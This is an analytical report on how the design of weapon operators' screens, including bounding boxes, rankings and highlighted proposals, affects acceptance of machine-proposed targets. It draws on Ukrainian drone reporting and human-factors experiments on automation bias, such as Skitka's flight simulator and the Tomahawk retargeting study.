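# How the design of an operator's screen changes acceptance of machine-proposed targets

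## What the operator is shown and what acceptance means

Software in drones, missiles and command systems can search a camera image for possible targets, mark what it finds on a screen and wait for a person to accept one. Much of what the public knows about such screens comes from the war in Ukraine. In *Smart weapons*, the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine says that its forces use more than 70 systems with AI or computer vision to strike targets, and that a human operator makes the final decision on each target.

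The operator makes that decision on a screen whose designer has already settled how many objects the software marks, whether it ranks them, whether one is highlighted from the start, whether a number shows the software's confidence, and how much the operator has to do before the weapon commits. Any of these choices may change how often operators accept a proposed target. The aim is a screen on which they accept the right targets and refuse the wrong ones. Psychologists and engineers have run experiments on the problem since the 1990s, mostly with pilots, doctors and students and only occasionally with weapons tasks, so much of the evidence for designing a targeting screen has to come from other fields.

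Here, a candidate is an object (in some studies an option, such as a missile to redirect) that the software presents for the operator's decision. A proposal is a candidate that the software singles out as the one to accept, by marking, ranking or preselecting it. For example, a screen with ten identical boxes shows ten candidates and no proposal, but if one box is a different colour, that candidate is a proposal.

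### From camera image to lock

The camera delivers a stream of still frames, and a detector, a neural network trained on labelled pictures, processes them one at a time. The Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine* reports that much of the software in Ukrainian drones is open source and names YOLOv8 ("You Only Look Once"), a free detector. For each frame, a detector of this kind produces a list of rectangles, each with its coordinates, a class such as "tank" or "truck", and a confidence score, usually between 0 and 1. The software deletes entries whose score falls below a threshold, removes duplicates where several rectangles cover the same vehicle, and draws the remaining rectangles, called bounding boxes, on the video.

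The threshold already decides part of what the operator can choose. Take an invented frame with three trucks and a shed. The detector gives two trucks in the open 0.92 and 0.71, the shed 0.55, and a truck under netting 0.48. With the threshold at 0.5 the operator sees three boxes, one of them round the shed, and no box on the third truck. Lower it to 0.4 and all three trucks have boxes, but so does the shed. Raise it to 0.6 and the shed's box disappears while the netted truck stays unmarked. No setting gives three trucks and nothing else. The operator sees none of this sorting, and an object at 0.48 looks exactly like an object that the detector never registered. (Whether things with a score of 0.7 turn out right 70% of the time is a separate matter, the calibration of the score.)

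The ministry states that its Avengers software detects 70% of the enemy equipment visible in the video streams of Vezha, a module of the Ukrainian command system DELTA, and takes 2.2 seconds per item. By that figure, the software leaves 30% of the visible equipment unmarked. The announcement does not include a rate for boxes drawn around the wrong thing, which is just as important for judging the screen.

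Classes are also coarse. Kate Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told the Kyiv Independent that models trained on the available footage, most of it from cheap analogue cameras, can tell a tank from a person but not a Russian soldier from a Ukrainian one, or a soldier from a civilian. A detector can therefore identify the class correctly and still propose the wrong target. From here on, a right proposal is one that the operator ought to accept, so a correctly labelled truck that belongs to a farmer is a wrong proposal.

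When the operator accepts, a second piece of software, the tracker, takes over. It finds the chosen object in each frame and steers the drone toward it. Because it runs on board, it keeps working when jamming cuts the radio link, which is the main military reason for having it. Simple trackers follow a patch of pixels and lose it in shadow or behind trees. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, whose company the Fourth Law makes vision modules, says its software recognises the vehicle itself, and that in one brigade the share of drones reaching their targets rose from 20% to 80%. This is a manufacturer's figure, and he calls the result preliminary. But James Andreasen, a US Army helicopter instructor who spent six months with the American assistance group for Ukraine, writes for West Point's Modern War Institute that a tracker can lock on to the wrong feature and that many experienced pilots still prefer to fly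 the final attack by hand.

Acceptance transfers both the choice of object and the flying to the machine. The pilot may be able to correct either while the link holds, but not after it fails. Official tests have so far concentrated on the flying. In *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones*, the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine describes a trial of seven manufacturers' guidance modules. The drone flew two kilometres, acquired a moving light armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres, and had to hit it in two out of three attempts with the pilot's hands off the controls. Six of the seven manufacturers passed. As the ministry describes it, the scenario contained one vehicle and nothing that a pilot should refuse.

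### Screens in use

The simplest screen in use shows no machine-made marks before the operator acts. The Kyiv Independent reports that on most Ukrainian first-person-view drones with this technology, the pilot finds a target on the video and clicks on it, and the drone then tracks it. The pilot can choose any object, such as a soldier or a bunker. The newspaper compares the software to the focus tracking that good cameras have had for years.

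LITAVR, an interceptor that the Ukrainian company F-Drones builds to bring down Russian attack drones, also proposes targets to its operator. According to *Defender Media shows video of how terminal guidance system works* (2026), on the news site Censor.NET, the software highlights a target at distances of up to about two kilometres, depending on the weather. The operator confirms it by eye and presses a button labelled "Intercept". The interceptor then flies in by itself, though the pilot can still control thrust and detonation. That single press confirms what the object is, authorises the attack and hands over the steering.

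An operator can confirm a target by eye only if they can make it out on the screen. A remark at the head of Vasyl Martyshchenko's report for Radio Svoboda, *«Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора»* ("Found it, hit it, now without an operator"), praises the AI because it can detect a target from a kilometre away and put a square on it when you may not see the target at all. In the UA.NEWS article *Ukrainian Kolibri FPV drones have been equipped with an artificial intelligence module*, a product manager at TAF Industries similarly says that the rectangles bring out targets the pilot might otherwise miss. That is a real benefit, but a pilot who presses the button while the object is still a few grey pixels has only the box to go on, so the acceptance adds no second judgement to the detector's.

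A third kind of screen fills the video with boxes. In December 2025 the German newspaper Bild analysed strike footage from the 1st Azov Corps of Ukraine's National Guard, shot near Pokrovsk. An English account reposted by OSINTukraine, *Ukrainian one-way attack drones adopt AI-assisted targeting while keeping humans in control*, says that potential targets have green boxes, "pre-recognized" targets have purple ones, and a box turns red once the operator approves the attack with the cursor. Censor.NET's Ukrainian summary of the Bild article, *Сили оборони України дедалі частіше застосовують дрони-камікадзе, оснащені ШІ* ("Ukraine's defence forces increasingly use AI-equipped kamikaze drones"), agrees about green and red but describes the purple-boxed targets as "priority". It adds that the operator can still choose which of the offered objects to mark as a priority.

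The two accounts differ on what purple means, which matters a good deal to anyone evaluating this screen. If purple means only that the software has recognised an object's type, the screen shows candidates and leaves the choice open. If the software assigns priority, purple is a proposal. If the operator assigns it, purple records the operator's own earlier choice, and there may be no machine proposal at all. Both accounts allow more than one of these readings, so a tester would have to settle the point with the developer before measuring anything.

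The HX-2, a combat drone from the German company Helsing, comes closest to giving its operator a finished proposal. A pilot who flies it told DW, in *AI drones made in Germany see duty on Ukraine's front line* (2026), that it can identify targets independently. Once he confirms the target the software has selected, the drone flies on alone. It cannot yet tell whether a target has already been destroyed, so it may propose a burnt-out truck. Getting better at recognising trucks would not prevent this error, because the software has correctly identified a truck.

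Published video of a strike may not show how its target was chosen. In *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys*, reprinted by Modern Ghana, France 24's Observers team studied clips of the American-designed Hornet drone in which a red square appears on a Russian truck before the strike. The team could not establish how much of the choice the software had made, and neither the manufacturer nor the Ukrainian army would say.

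### Ten levels of automation

Engineers often place such systems on a ten-level scale that Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank developed in 1978 for remotely operated undersea vehicles. Mary Cummings, an engineer and former US Navy pilot, used the scale in 2004 to discuss decision aids for time-critical military tasks. At level 1 the human does everything, and at level 10 the computer acts without regard to the human. Design choices about acceptance arise at levels 2 to 6.

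| Level | What the computer does | What the screen's designer has to settle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | Nothing about acceptance |
| **2** | Offers a complete set of options | How many candidates to show |
| **3** | Narrows the options to a few | How to filter and whether to rank |
| **4** | Suggests one option | How to mark the proposal |
| **5** | Carries out the suggestion if the human approves | How much approval demands of the operator |
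| **6** | Allows the human a limited time to veto before it acts | How long the veto window lasts |
| 7 | Acts, then informs the human | Nothing about acceptance |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the human only on request | Nothing about acceptance |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the human only if it computes that it should | Nothing about acceptance |
| 10 | Chooses and acts, and ignores the human | Nothing about acceptance |

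The scale was not made for bounding boxes and does not always fit them. Level 2 assumes a complete set of options, which a detector that finds 70% of the equipment in view does not supply. A system can also be at different levels for different tasks. On the click-anything drone, choosing the target is at level 1 and the final approach is much higher. The Azov screen is at level 2 or 3 if purple only means "recognised" and at level 4 if it means "take this one". LITAVR and the HX-2 are at level 5, because the machine executes once the operator approves. Ukraine's Octopus interceptor is above level 5. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief describes it as designed to destroy incoming drones under supervision, without a human approving each intercept. Whether that is level 6 or 7 depends on whether the supervisor has time to stop it.

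### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

People can rely on a machine's advice too much or too little, which Parasuraman and Riley called "misuse" and "disuse" in 1997. Later writers mostly use the terms "automation bias" and "algorithm aversion".

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output without looking for contrary evidence, or despite it. It can lead to two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on a wrong proposal, such as confirming a box round a tractor that the software has labelled a tank. An omission error is missing something because the machine did not point it out, such as the truck under the netting at 0.48. Algorithm aversion is rejecting correct machine advice.

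Some researchers define these terms differently. A team that included Clegg, Vieane and Sebok reserves "automation bias" for errors that follow incorrect advice and attributes failures after missing advice to complacency. Alberdi and colleagues (2009) argue that words like "over-reliance" suggest a lazy or credulous user, and so steer organisations toward more training, when several different mechanisms can produce the same mistake. This applies to targeting too, where a decoy good enough to deceive a careful observer produces a commission error without any bias, and a screen that gives the operator one second to decide may lead anybody to make one.

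### The simulated-flight experiment

The experiment that writers on automation bias cite most often is about flying, not weapons. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people who flew a simple flight simulator with and without a computer aid. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, gives the fullest account of the procedure, and the first study in that report matches the published experiment in design and results.

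Eighty students sat one at a time at a computer whose screen had four parts. In one they kept a moving circle centred with a joystick, which took most of their attention. In another a small square crossed a map, and they pressed a coloured button whenever it reached a waypoint. A third held gauges that occasionally moved into a red zone, and the students had to press another button when this happened. The fourth part showed half the students messages from an "Automated Monitoring Aid" with announcements of events and instructions on what to press, and was blank for the rest. Each student flew eight flights of a little over eight minutes each, with 100 events in all.

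For the aided group, Skitka set the aid to give a correct message on 88 events, no message on six and a wrong message on six. She told these students that the aid could miss things or give faulty information, and that the gauges and the map were always accurate. They could therefore detect any wrong message by glancing at the gauge.

| Average per participant | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
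| Events missed, of the 6 on which the aid was silent | 2.44 (41%) | 0.18 (3%) |
| Wrong directives followed, of 6 | 3.92 (65%) | no directives to follow |
| Correct responses, of the 88 events on which the aid was right | 83.03 (94%) | 71.85 (82%) |
| Correct responses, of all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Cummings correctly quotes the figures as 41% against 3% for omission errors and 65% for commission errors. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) took the same three from the journal paper. In the NASA report, Skitka's discussion mistakenly gives the aided students "a 65% accuracy rate" on the six events with no message. They missed an average of 2.44 of the six, so they noticed 59%. The 65% is their error rate on the wrong directives.

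The numbers are striking, but they support narrower claims than people usually cite them for. Skitka counted an event as missed only if the student pressed nothing, so pressing the wrong button counted as noticing it. This lenient rule may partly explain why unaided students look nearly perfect on the six special events, though they responded correctly to only 82% of ordinary ones. The rule applied to both groups, however, so it cannot explain the gap between them. The 65% figure has no comparison group because students without an aid had no wrong advice to follow. The subjects were also undergraduates earning course credit, with no lives at stake.

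Professionals did no better in the one comparable case. Aviation Today describes pilots on simulated flights, with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. A warning system gave a false engine fire message. Although the researchers had reminded the pilots beforehand that five other indicators of fire were available, virtually all of them shut down an engine, and afterwards wrote in a questionnaire that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

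Skitka also found that students who said the aid let them offload responsibility for the gauges and waypoints followed more wrong directives (a correlation of 0.66), while students who thought it made more mistakes followed fewer (−0.44). The aided group as a whole underestimated the aid, guessing that about 82% of its directives were right when the true figure was 94%. They still followed most of its wrong directives, so it is hard to explain the errors by too much trust alone.

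A second study in the same report tried three remedies on 144 students, working alone or in pairs. Adding the word "Verify" to every directive on the screen made no measurable difference, and neither did adding a second crew member. Telling students that they must verify every directive did not help significantly either. Students taught about omission and commission errors beforehand followed fewer wrong directives, 2.59 of six compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but their omission errors did not change. The result for "Verify" is the most useful for a designer, because a written reminder is so easy to add.

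People who retell the experiment often leave out the last row of the table, which shows that students with the aid gave about five more correct responses over all 100 events than students without it. The abstract of the 1999 paper says that people without automation outperformed those with it, which is true of the events on which the aid was silent. By subtraction, the aided students gained about eleven correct responses on the 88 events where the aid was right and lost about six on the twelve where it was silent or wrong. If the aid had been silent or wrong more often, the total could have favored the students without it.

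### Four outcomes of a proposal

Each proposal is right or wrong, and the operator accepts or refuses it.

| | Operator accepts | Operator refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Right proposal | The weapon goes to a valid target | A valid target escapes, or the operator loses time finding it again (algorithm aversion, if it happens as a habit) |
| Wrong proposal | Commission error: the weapon goes to something it should not hit | The operator has prevented a mistake |

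The table has no cell for omission errors, because they involve objects that the software never proposed. A test that records only responses to proposals will miss them.

The acceptance rate is the share of proposals that the operator accepts. Commentators sometimes read a high rate as evidence that human control has become a formality. The Cipher Brief article raises the concern of "rubber-stamping" because Avengers can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week, which is more than one a minute around the clock. The concern is reasonable, but the acceptance rate cannot confirm it. If 90 of 100 proposals are right, an operator who accepts only those 90 has an acceptance rate of 90%. An operator who never looks at the picture and refuses every tenth proposal to appear diligent has the same rate, but accepts about 81 right proposals and nine wrong ones. Distinguishing the two operators requires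 separate acceptance rates for right and wrong proposals, which are 100% and 0% for the first operator and about 90% each for the second.

Real data from Skitka's students show the same thing. If a correct response to a correct message counts as acceptance, the students accepted about 92% of the aid's directives, and 94% of the directives were right. But they followed 65% of the wrong directives, so an auditor who had only the first two numbers would have mistakenly called the match nearly ideal.

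A low acceptance rate is not reliable evidence of care either. It may come from an operator who catches many mistakes, a detector that makes many, or an operator who has stopped trusting the machine and rejects good proposals along with bad. Signal detection theory separates how well a person tells right from wrong proposals (sensitivity) from how ready the person is to say yes (criterion). The errors also differ in their consequences. Refusing a right proposal may lose a truck that another drone finds ten minutes later, or let an attack drone through to a city. Accepting a wrong one may kill the people in a civilian car. An evaluator needs separate acceptance rates for right and wrong proposals, and measuring the second requires a supply of wrong proposals and somebody who knows which they were.

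## Ranked recommendation or plain list: the Tomahawk retargeting experiment

While the US Navy was developing the Tactical Tomahawk, a cruise missile that an operator can redirect in flight, Mary Cummings ran an experiment with Stephanie Guerlain of the University of Virginia. They wanted to know whether the operator's screen should rank the missiles available for a new target or only list them, and they deliberately included wrong proposals. Their draft article, *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, describes the experiment.

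Nobody could redirect earlier Tomahawks after launch, so there were no operators doing that job to watch or interview. Cummings and Guerlain (2003), in *The tactical Tomahawk conundrum*, treat this as a design problem in itself. The lack of operators also meant the experiment had to use people who had never done the job.

The Navy expected a single strike to involve up to 128 missiles, some of them circling overhead until an operator gave them a target. During the strike a new target might turn up, such as a mobile air-defence launcher that reveals its position only when it starts to transmit. The operator receives this target over a data link and has to choose which missile to send, without judging whether the target is valid. A bad choice can send a missile poorly suited to the target, or take one from a planned target that needed it more.

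### The decision matrix

To support this choice, Cummings and Guerlain designed a grid they call a decision matrix. Each row is a missile that the operator can still redirect, and each column is a target, with the new target's column in red. A shaded cell with the letter D shows where a missile is currently heading. A time in brackets shows how long the operator has left to decide whether to send the missile to that target, and an empty cell means the missile cannot go there. Rows at the bottom compare the number of missiles each target requires with the number allocated to it, so the operator can see which targets a diversion would leave short.

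The ranked version adds a circle beside each candidate missile's remaining time. The circle is white for a poor fit and completely black for the best fit, which is the proposed missile. The sample in the draft ranks three candidates. An algorithm calculates the fit from the time to impact, the priorities already assigned to the missile and the target, and how much longer the missile can loiter.

In an invented example, missile A could reach the launcher soonest and its planned target matters little, so it gets the black circle, while B gets a half-filled one and C a white one. But the operator has just heard that a second, more dangerous launcher will probably appear within 20 minutes, in an area that only A can reach. B is now the better choice for the first launcher, but A keeps the black circle because the algorithm has no input for such a rumour.

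### The experiment

Cummings and Guerlain tested the two versions on paper before building any software. They drew the matrix in PowerPoint and printed it, citing earlier work in which paper prototypes produced usability results similar to those from computer prototypes. Seventy undergraduates from a Virginia course on human-machine interfaces trained for about an hour and a half with a slide presentation and six practice sessions, then took a quiz on the symbols and on reading the matrix. Six did badly, so the experimenters continued with the other 64.

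Each student did two trials about five minutes apart, one with the circles and one without, and the experimenters varied which came first. In each trial the students heard a briefing on the scenario and saw a projected map of the missiles and targets. They then circled their choice of missile on the paper matrix while a fellow student timed them with a stopwatch.

In the trial with the circles, half of the students also had intelligence that the algorithm could not use and that made the top-ranked missile the wrong answer. For the other half, the top-ranked missile was right.

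| Comparison | Who was compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Decision time, circles against no circles | The same 64 students | Faster with circles, F(1,62) = 37.1, p below .001 |
| Decision time, right against wrong recommendation | Two halves of the group | No difference |
| Correct choices, circles against no circles | The same 64 students | No significant difference, p = .222 |
| Correct choices, right against wrong recommendation | Two halves of the group | More wrong answers after a wrong recommendation, p = .024 |

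The time saving is the firmest result. The circles account for about 37% of the variation in decision time (partial eta squared = .374) once the analysis has set aside other sources. However, Cummings and Guerlain give no average times, so a designer cannot tell whether the ranking saved two seconds or thirty. A few seconds would seldom matter in the sample matrix, where most deadlines are several minutes away, but they might matter a lot to the pilot of an interceptor.

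Students who had conflicting intelligence took no longer than students who did not. Noticing the conflict and working through it would probably have taken extra time, so the result fits the idea that many accepted the ranking as it stood. However, each student did only one trial, timed with a hand-held stopwatch, and this method could easily miss a short pause.

### Checking the accuracy result

People who cite the experiment as evidence of automation bias rely on the last row of the table, which has several problems.

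Cummings and Guerlain used the McNemar test for both accuracy comparisons. The test is for pairs of yes-or-no results, such as two answers from one person, and counts only the pairs in which the results differ. If the circles made no difference, about as many students should be right only with them as right only without them. The test suits the comparison of circles with no circles because every student did both.

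The test requires paired data, so it does not suit the comparison of right with wrong recommendations, because each student saw only one or the other. The 62 in F(1,62) also suggests two separate groups, since it equals 64 students minus two groups. The authors may have compared the answers of students who got a wrong recommendation with the same students' answers on trials without circles. That would be a legitimate use of the test, but it is not the comparison they describe. For two separate groups, the usual choice is a chi-square test or Fisher's exact test on the counts of right and wrong answers in each group. Those counts appear only in a bar chart with an axis marked in fives, so a reader can redo the test only roughly.

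If, hypothetically, 28 of 32 students were right after a right recommendation and 20 of 32 after a wrong one, the chi-square test would give a p-value of about .02, close to the reported one. Accuracy would drop by 25 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 5 to 45. Even if the finding is still significant under the proper test, the group is too small to estimate the size of the effect precisely.

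The students with a wrong recommendation also had a harder problem, and changing the test would not correct for that. The recommendation was wrong because of extra intelligence, which they had to remember from outside the matrix and interpret. Some would probably have chosen badly without any circles. To separate the two effects, the experimenters needed to give the same intelligence to students without circles and compare the error rates, but Cummings and Guerlain do not report that comparison.

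The count of wrong answers also differs from an acceptance rate, because a student who refuses the black circle can still pick the wrong one of the other two missiles. The count therefore mixes commission errors with independent mistakes, so anyone who repeats the experiment should record which missile each student chose.

The lack of an overall difference (p = .222) is weak evidence that ranking leaves accuracy unchanged. Half of the recommendations were wrong, so a gain from the right ones and a loss from the wrong ones could have cancelled out. Suppose a share r of recommendations is right, and ranking raises accuracy by g when the recommendation is right and lowers it by l when it is wrong. Ranking then increases the total number of correct choices if r × g > (1 − r) × l, or r > l / (g + l). For example, if right recommendations add 5 points and wrong ones subtract 25, more than 83% of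 recommendations must be right.

Applying the same formula to the results from Skitka's flight-simulator students shows that their aid would have had to be right on about 80% of events to break even. It was right on 88%. This calculation assumes that people would rely on a worse aid just as much, which they might not, and it gives every error the same weight. The Tomahawk experiment fixed r at 50%, and the paper reports neither g nor l, so the experiment cannot show whether a ranking that is usually right would help.

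There does not seem to be a published version, which might have settled some of this. The draft is marked as under review at the journal *Cognition, Technology, and Work*. Cummings's publication list at the Mason Autonomy and Robotics Center does not include it among her journal articles from 2006 to 2022. Cummings and Guerlain did publish an article in *Human Factors*, *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles* (2007), but it is on a different subject. Cummings's 2004 conference paper on time-critical decision aids also covers the experiment, but it describes the groups and the levels of automation differently from the draft.

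The draft is also inconsistent about the levels. Cummings and Guerlain call the plain matrix level 1 and the ranked one level 2 when they introduce the experiment, but elsewhere they put a recommendation of the best three missiles at level 4. Going by the wording of Sheridan and Verplank's scale, a plain list of usable missiles is at level 2 or 3, and a ranked list with one black circle is somewhere between 3 and 4. Anyone quoting the result would do better to describe the two screens than to give their level numbers.

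Finally, the subjects were students on a course about interfaces. Some may have already known about automation bias, and none had commanded a missile. Relying on students is a common weakness in the field. Jamieson and Skraaning, who doubt that laboratory findings on levels of automation apply to complex work, point out that only four of the 18 studies in a well-known meta-analysis included anyone other than students.

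### Filter by machine, choose by hand

Cummings and Guerlain had reasons to be wary of ranking before they tested it. These came from the decision ladder, a diagram that Jens Rasmussen developed in the 1970s to map how people make decisions in control tasks. It shows what has to be worked out and the states of knowledge that result, whether a person or a computer does the work. The left side climbs from the first alert to an understanding of the situation, the top is the judgement, and the right side descends through planning to action.

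For the Tomahawk, the left side starts when a new target appears. A person or a computer must examine how the missiles and targets relate and find the missiles that could strike it. At the top, the person or computer weighs the candidates and predicts what would happen if each were diverted, repeating this until one looks good enough. The right side covers choosing the missile, writing the procedure and sending the command.

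An expert can skip rungs. If a superior orders the operator to use a particular missile, the operator goes straight from the alert to the right side of the ladder without comparing the candidates. Cummings and Guerlain proposed that software creates similar shortcuts. A designer can draw each shortcut on the ladder, see which states of knowledge the operator would miss, and ask whether the operator will need them later.

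Cummings and Guerlain gave the software the job of finding candidate missiles. This step applies fixed rules, such as whether a missile has enough fuel and the right warhead, and the rules are the same for a person and a computer. Checking 128 missiles by hand would overwhelm an operator, and leaving the step to the software doesn't deprive the operator of any knowledge needed later.

Choosing among the candidates is different because "best" has no fixed meaning. The operator may know that another target is likely to appear soon, or that one missile's communications are failing, and the algorithm accounts for neither. A ranking also lets the operator go straight from the alert to the final confirmation, and so approve or reject a missile without comparing it with the other candidates. Cummings and Guerlain expected automation bias to appear at that point, because the operator has nothing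 to check the proposal against. An interceptor pilot who sees only a box around the target is in a similar position.

Elix and Naikar (2008), who worked on a future Australian early-warning aircraft, note that analysts had mainly drawn decision ladders for existing systems and had no set method for future ones. Cummings and Guerlain had no Tomahawk operators to study, so they had to guess the ladder's steps. Li and Burns (2017), in *Modeling Automation With Cognitive Work Analysis to Support Human-Automation Coordination*, later added a layer to the ladder for a financial trading system, to show which functions belong to the trader and which to the automation.

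Cummings and Guerlain called the results ambiguous and cautiously left recommendations out of the next prototype. The software would fill in the cells for missiles that could reach the new target, and the operator would choose among them with no recommendations circled. They presented this as a starting point for a new weapon interface and planned to reconsider recommendations after more testing. They also cited a study of pilots in icing conditions, in which those given wrong advice did worse than those given none.

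The experiment provides some evidence for only half of the rule that came out of it, filter by machine and choose by hand. Both paper versions left cells empty for missiles that could not reach the target, so the software had done the filtering in both, and the experiment could test only the choosing. A later study, *Measuring the effectiveness of a "decision matrix" for missile retargeting decisions* (Jones and Guerlain, 2004), comes closer to testing the filtering. It had 42 students supervise 8, 12 or 16 missiles with or without the matrix, and concluded that the matrix was useful. But the matrix also shows the deadlines and current assignments in one place, so its benefit may not come from the filtering.

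The first half of the rule needs more care on a targeting screen than it did for missiles. Software can look up a missile's fuel and warhead type, so an empty cell is reliable if those facts are recorded correctly. An object detector filters by confidence score, so its list may leave out the right answer, as with the truck under the netting. The rule fits best where the software excludes objects on grounds that someone can verify, such as being outside the weapon's range or inside a no-strike area, though these also depend on accurate positions. Filtering by detector score would need its own test that counts the missed objects.

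The second half carries over better, at least where the operator knows something that the software does not. A drone pilot may have heard on the radio that friendly troops have just moved into a tree line, as the Tomahawk students had heard about intelligence that was not in the matrix. But the students never had to decide whether a target was what it appeared to be. They also never saw a screen with just one candidate marked, because the experiment compared only a ranked list with a plain one. It therefore does not show how people respond to a single highlighted box, or whether such a box would be better or worse than a black circle among paler ones.

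Cummings (2006), in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, gives another reason to accept the extra work of choosing by hand. She argues that a recommendation can become a "moral buffer" that lets people distance themselves from their actions, and that the danger is greatest with weapons and medical systems. Operators can tell themselves that they only followed the computer. This fits Skitka's finding that students who offloaded responsibility onto the aid followed more of its wrong directives. But Cummings relies mainly on research about obedience, distance in killing and how people blame computers. None of it compares a ranked list with a plain one, so the claim that removing the circles would make operators feel more responsible is still untested.

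### The later prototype

The next version ran on two screens. *The Need for Command and Control Instant Message Adaptive Interfaces* (Cummings, 2004) describes a map of the missiles and targets on the right screen, with a time bar for each missile's flight. The left screen showed the decision matrix above or beside a chat window. Cummings tested this version on 42 Navy subjects, who had to monitor missiles in flight and redirect them when new orders came. They were a better match for real operators than the students were.

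Cummings used the chat window to measure workload. It showed subjects questions, such as how many missiles would have hit their targets by a given time, and she took slower answers as a sign of higher workload. Workload rose during retargeting and with the number of missiles. She had repeatedly told subjects that redirecting missiles came first and chat last, but many kept answering messages while an urgent retargeting problem waited. She classed subjects as "chatty" if they were still replying ten seconds after notice of such a problem. Chatty subjects had lower overall scores for speed and accuracy (correlation −0.29), although Cummings calls this analysis exploratory because she had not planned it.

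The result matters for the choice between a ranked and a plain list because choosing by hand takes attention that a real operator also needs for other tasks. The students in the classroom had only the matrix to think about.

The Navy's fielded product, the Tactical Tomahawk Weapon Control System, is separate from this prototype. *Tomahawk Cruise Missile Control* (2004), an article in the defence software journal *CrossTalk*, presents the fielded product as the system for American and British naval crews. Cummings and Guerlain's design decision applied to their prototype, so it is not evidence of what those crews see.

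Cummings's account of the two-screen tests includes no comparison of the matrix with and without circles, although she and Guerlain had meant to return to the question. Such a comparison would need to include the chat window, because a distracted operator could save the most time with a ranking but is also the least likely to check it.

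## One marked object or several

The Tomahawk experiment did not show how people respond when the screen singles out one option and shows nothing else. Other experiments provide part of the answer. Most compare software that only lays out the options or the facts with software that also names the best choice, in tasks ranging from air defence to flight planning. A smaller number put boxes on sensor images, which is closer to what a drone pilot sees.

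### Listing the options or naming the best

Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman compared all three kinds of display in *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task* (2007). Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo also describe the experiment's set-up and main results in *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems* (2007).

Participants saw a battlefield map with enemy and friendly units. They had to find the most dangerous enemy unit and pick a friendly unit to engage it. The software helped in one of four ways. One version listed possible pairings of enemy and friendly units, with facts such as the distance between them, and left the choice to the participant. The other three gave advice by showing all the pairings in order of priority, only the top three, or only the best one. The advice was right 80% of the time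 in one condition and 60% in the other.

When the advice was right, accuracy was lowest with the plain list, higher with the ranked list, higher again with the top three, and highest with the single best choice. The advice also made decisions faster. When the advice was wrong, accuracy fell steeply with the ranked list, the top three and the single choice, but not with the plain list.

So a short ranked list isn't a safe compromise between showing one proposal and showing none. The full ranked list is the best evidence for this, because it contained every pairing and could only be wrong in its order, yet people still passed over the right answer. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo give much the same explanation that Cummings and Guerlain gave for their worry about ranked missiles, which is that operators may stop weighing the options once the software has assigned values to them.

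The fall was larger when the advice was right 80% of the time than when it was right 60% of the time, presumably because people have little reason to look for rare errors. The more reliable aid can still be safer, though by less than its reliability suggests. Suppose, with invented figures, that operators follow half of the wrong proposals from the 80% aid and 30% of those from the 60% aid. Over 1,000 proposals, they would make 100 commission errors from the 80% aid's 200 wrong proposals, and 120 from the 60% aid's 400.

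Crocoll and Coury found the same pattern earlier in *Status or Recommendation* (1990), with a task closer to the one in this report. Participants identified aircraft and decided whether to engage them, as an air-defence crew would. The software gave them either a recommended identification or information about the aircraft's status, from which they drew their own conclusion. Both were sometimes wrong, and wrong recommendations harmed performance more than wrong status information did.

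Professionals show the effect too. Sarter and Schroeder (2001) tested pilots in simulated icing, where ice on the wing and ice on the tailplane call for different responses. One aid indicated where the ice was, and another also recommended a response. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, report that pilots did better with either aid than with none when the aid was accurate, and worse when it was inaccurate. The loss was larger with the aid that recommended a response. Pilots followed the wrong advice even though they could feel from the aircraft's motion that it didn't fit.

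Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) studied airline pilots replanning a route around bad weather with three versions of a planning tool. In the first, pilots sketched routes and the computer worked out the consequences. In the second, they could also ask for a route that met their requirements, such as a limit on turbulence. In the third and most automated version, the computer proposed a route at the outset. When that route was poor, pilots who had received it were more likely to choose it than pilots who had to look for a route themselves. The timing of the proposal matters for a targeting screen because a detector usually draws its box before the operator has studied the scene.

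### An experiment that found no such difference

Manzey and colleagues ran the most detailed test of whether operators make fewer commission errors when an aid does less for them, and found no measurable difference. They trained 56 engineering students to supervise a simulated life-support system in a space capsule. When an alarm went off, a student had to work out which of nine faults had occurred and order the matching repair. Fourteen students had no aid. The others, in three groups, had an aid that named the fault. The first group's aid did only that, the second group's also listed the actions to take, and the third group's carried them out once the student confirmed.

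The aid gave the correct diagnosis 18 times in a row and then a wrong one. The experimenters had warned the students that the aid was not perfect and told them to check its diagnoses, which they could do by opening a few readings on the screen.

| What the aid did | Students who followed the wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Named the fault | 6 of 14 (43%) |
| Named the fault and listed the actions | 7 of 14 (50%) |
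| Named the fault and acted after confirmation | 5 of 14 (36%) |

In the unaided group, one of the 14 students misdiagnosed the same fault.

This is evidence against the idea that each further step of automation brings more commission errors, and it conflicts with the icing study, where the more automated aid did more harm. But it is weak evidence that the steps make no difference, because each student saw only one wrong diagnosis and the groups differ by one or two people. A rough 95% confidence interval for the gap between the highest and lowest rates runs from about 20 percentage points in one direction to about 50 in the other.

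The experiment by Manzey and colleagues also provides little evidence about showing one proposal rather than several. All three aids gave the student a single diagnosis and differed in how much help followed. None listed possible faults, so the experiment had no equivalent of the plain list that protected Rovira's participants. The two results are consistent if the harm comes from naming a single answer and whatever the software adds later matters less. Manzey and colleagues did not test that explanation, though doing so would take only one more group.

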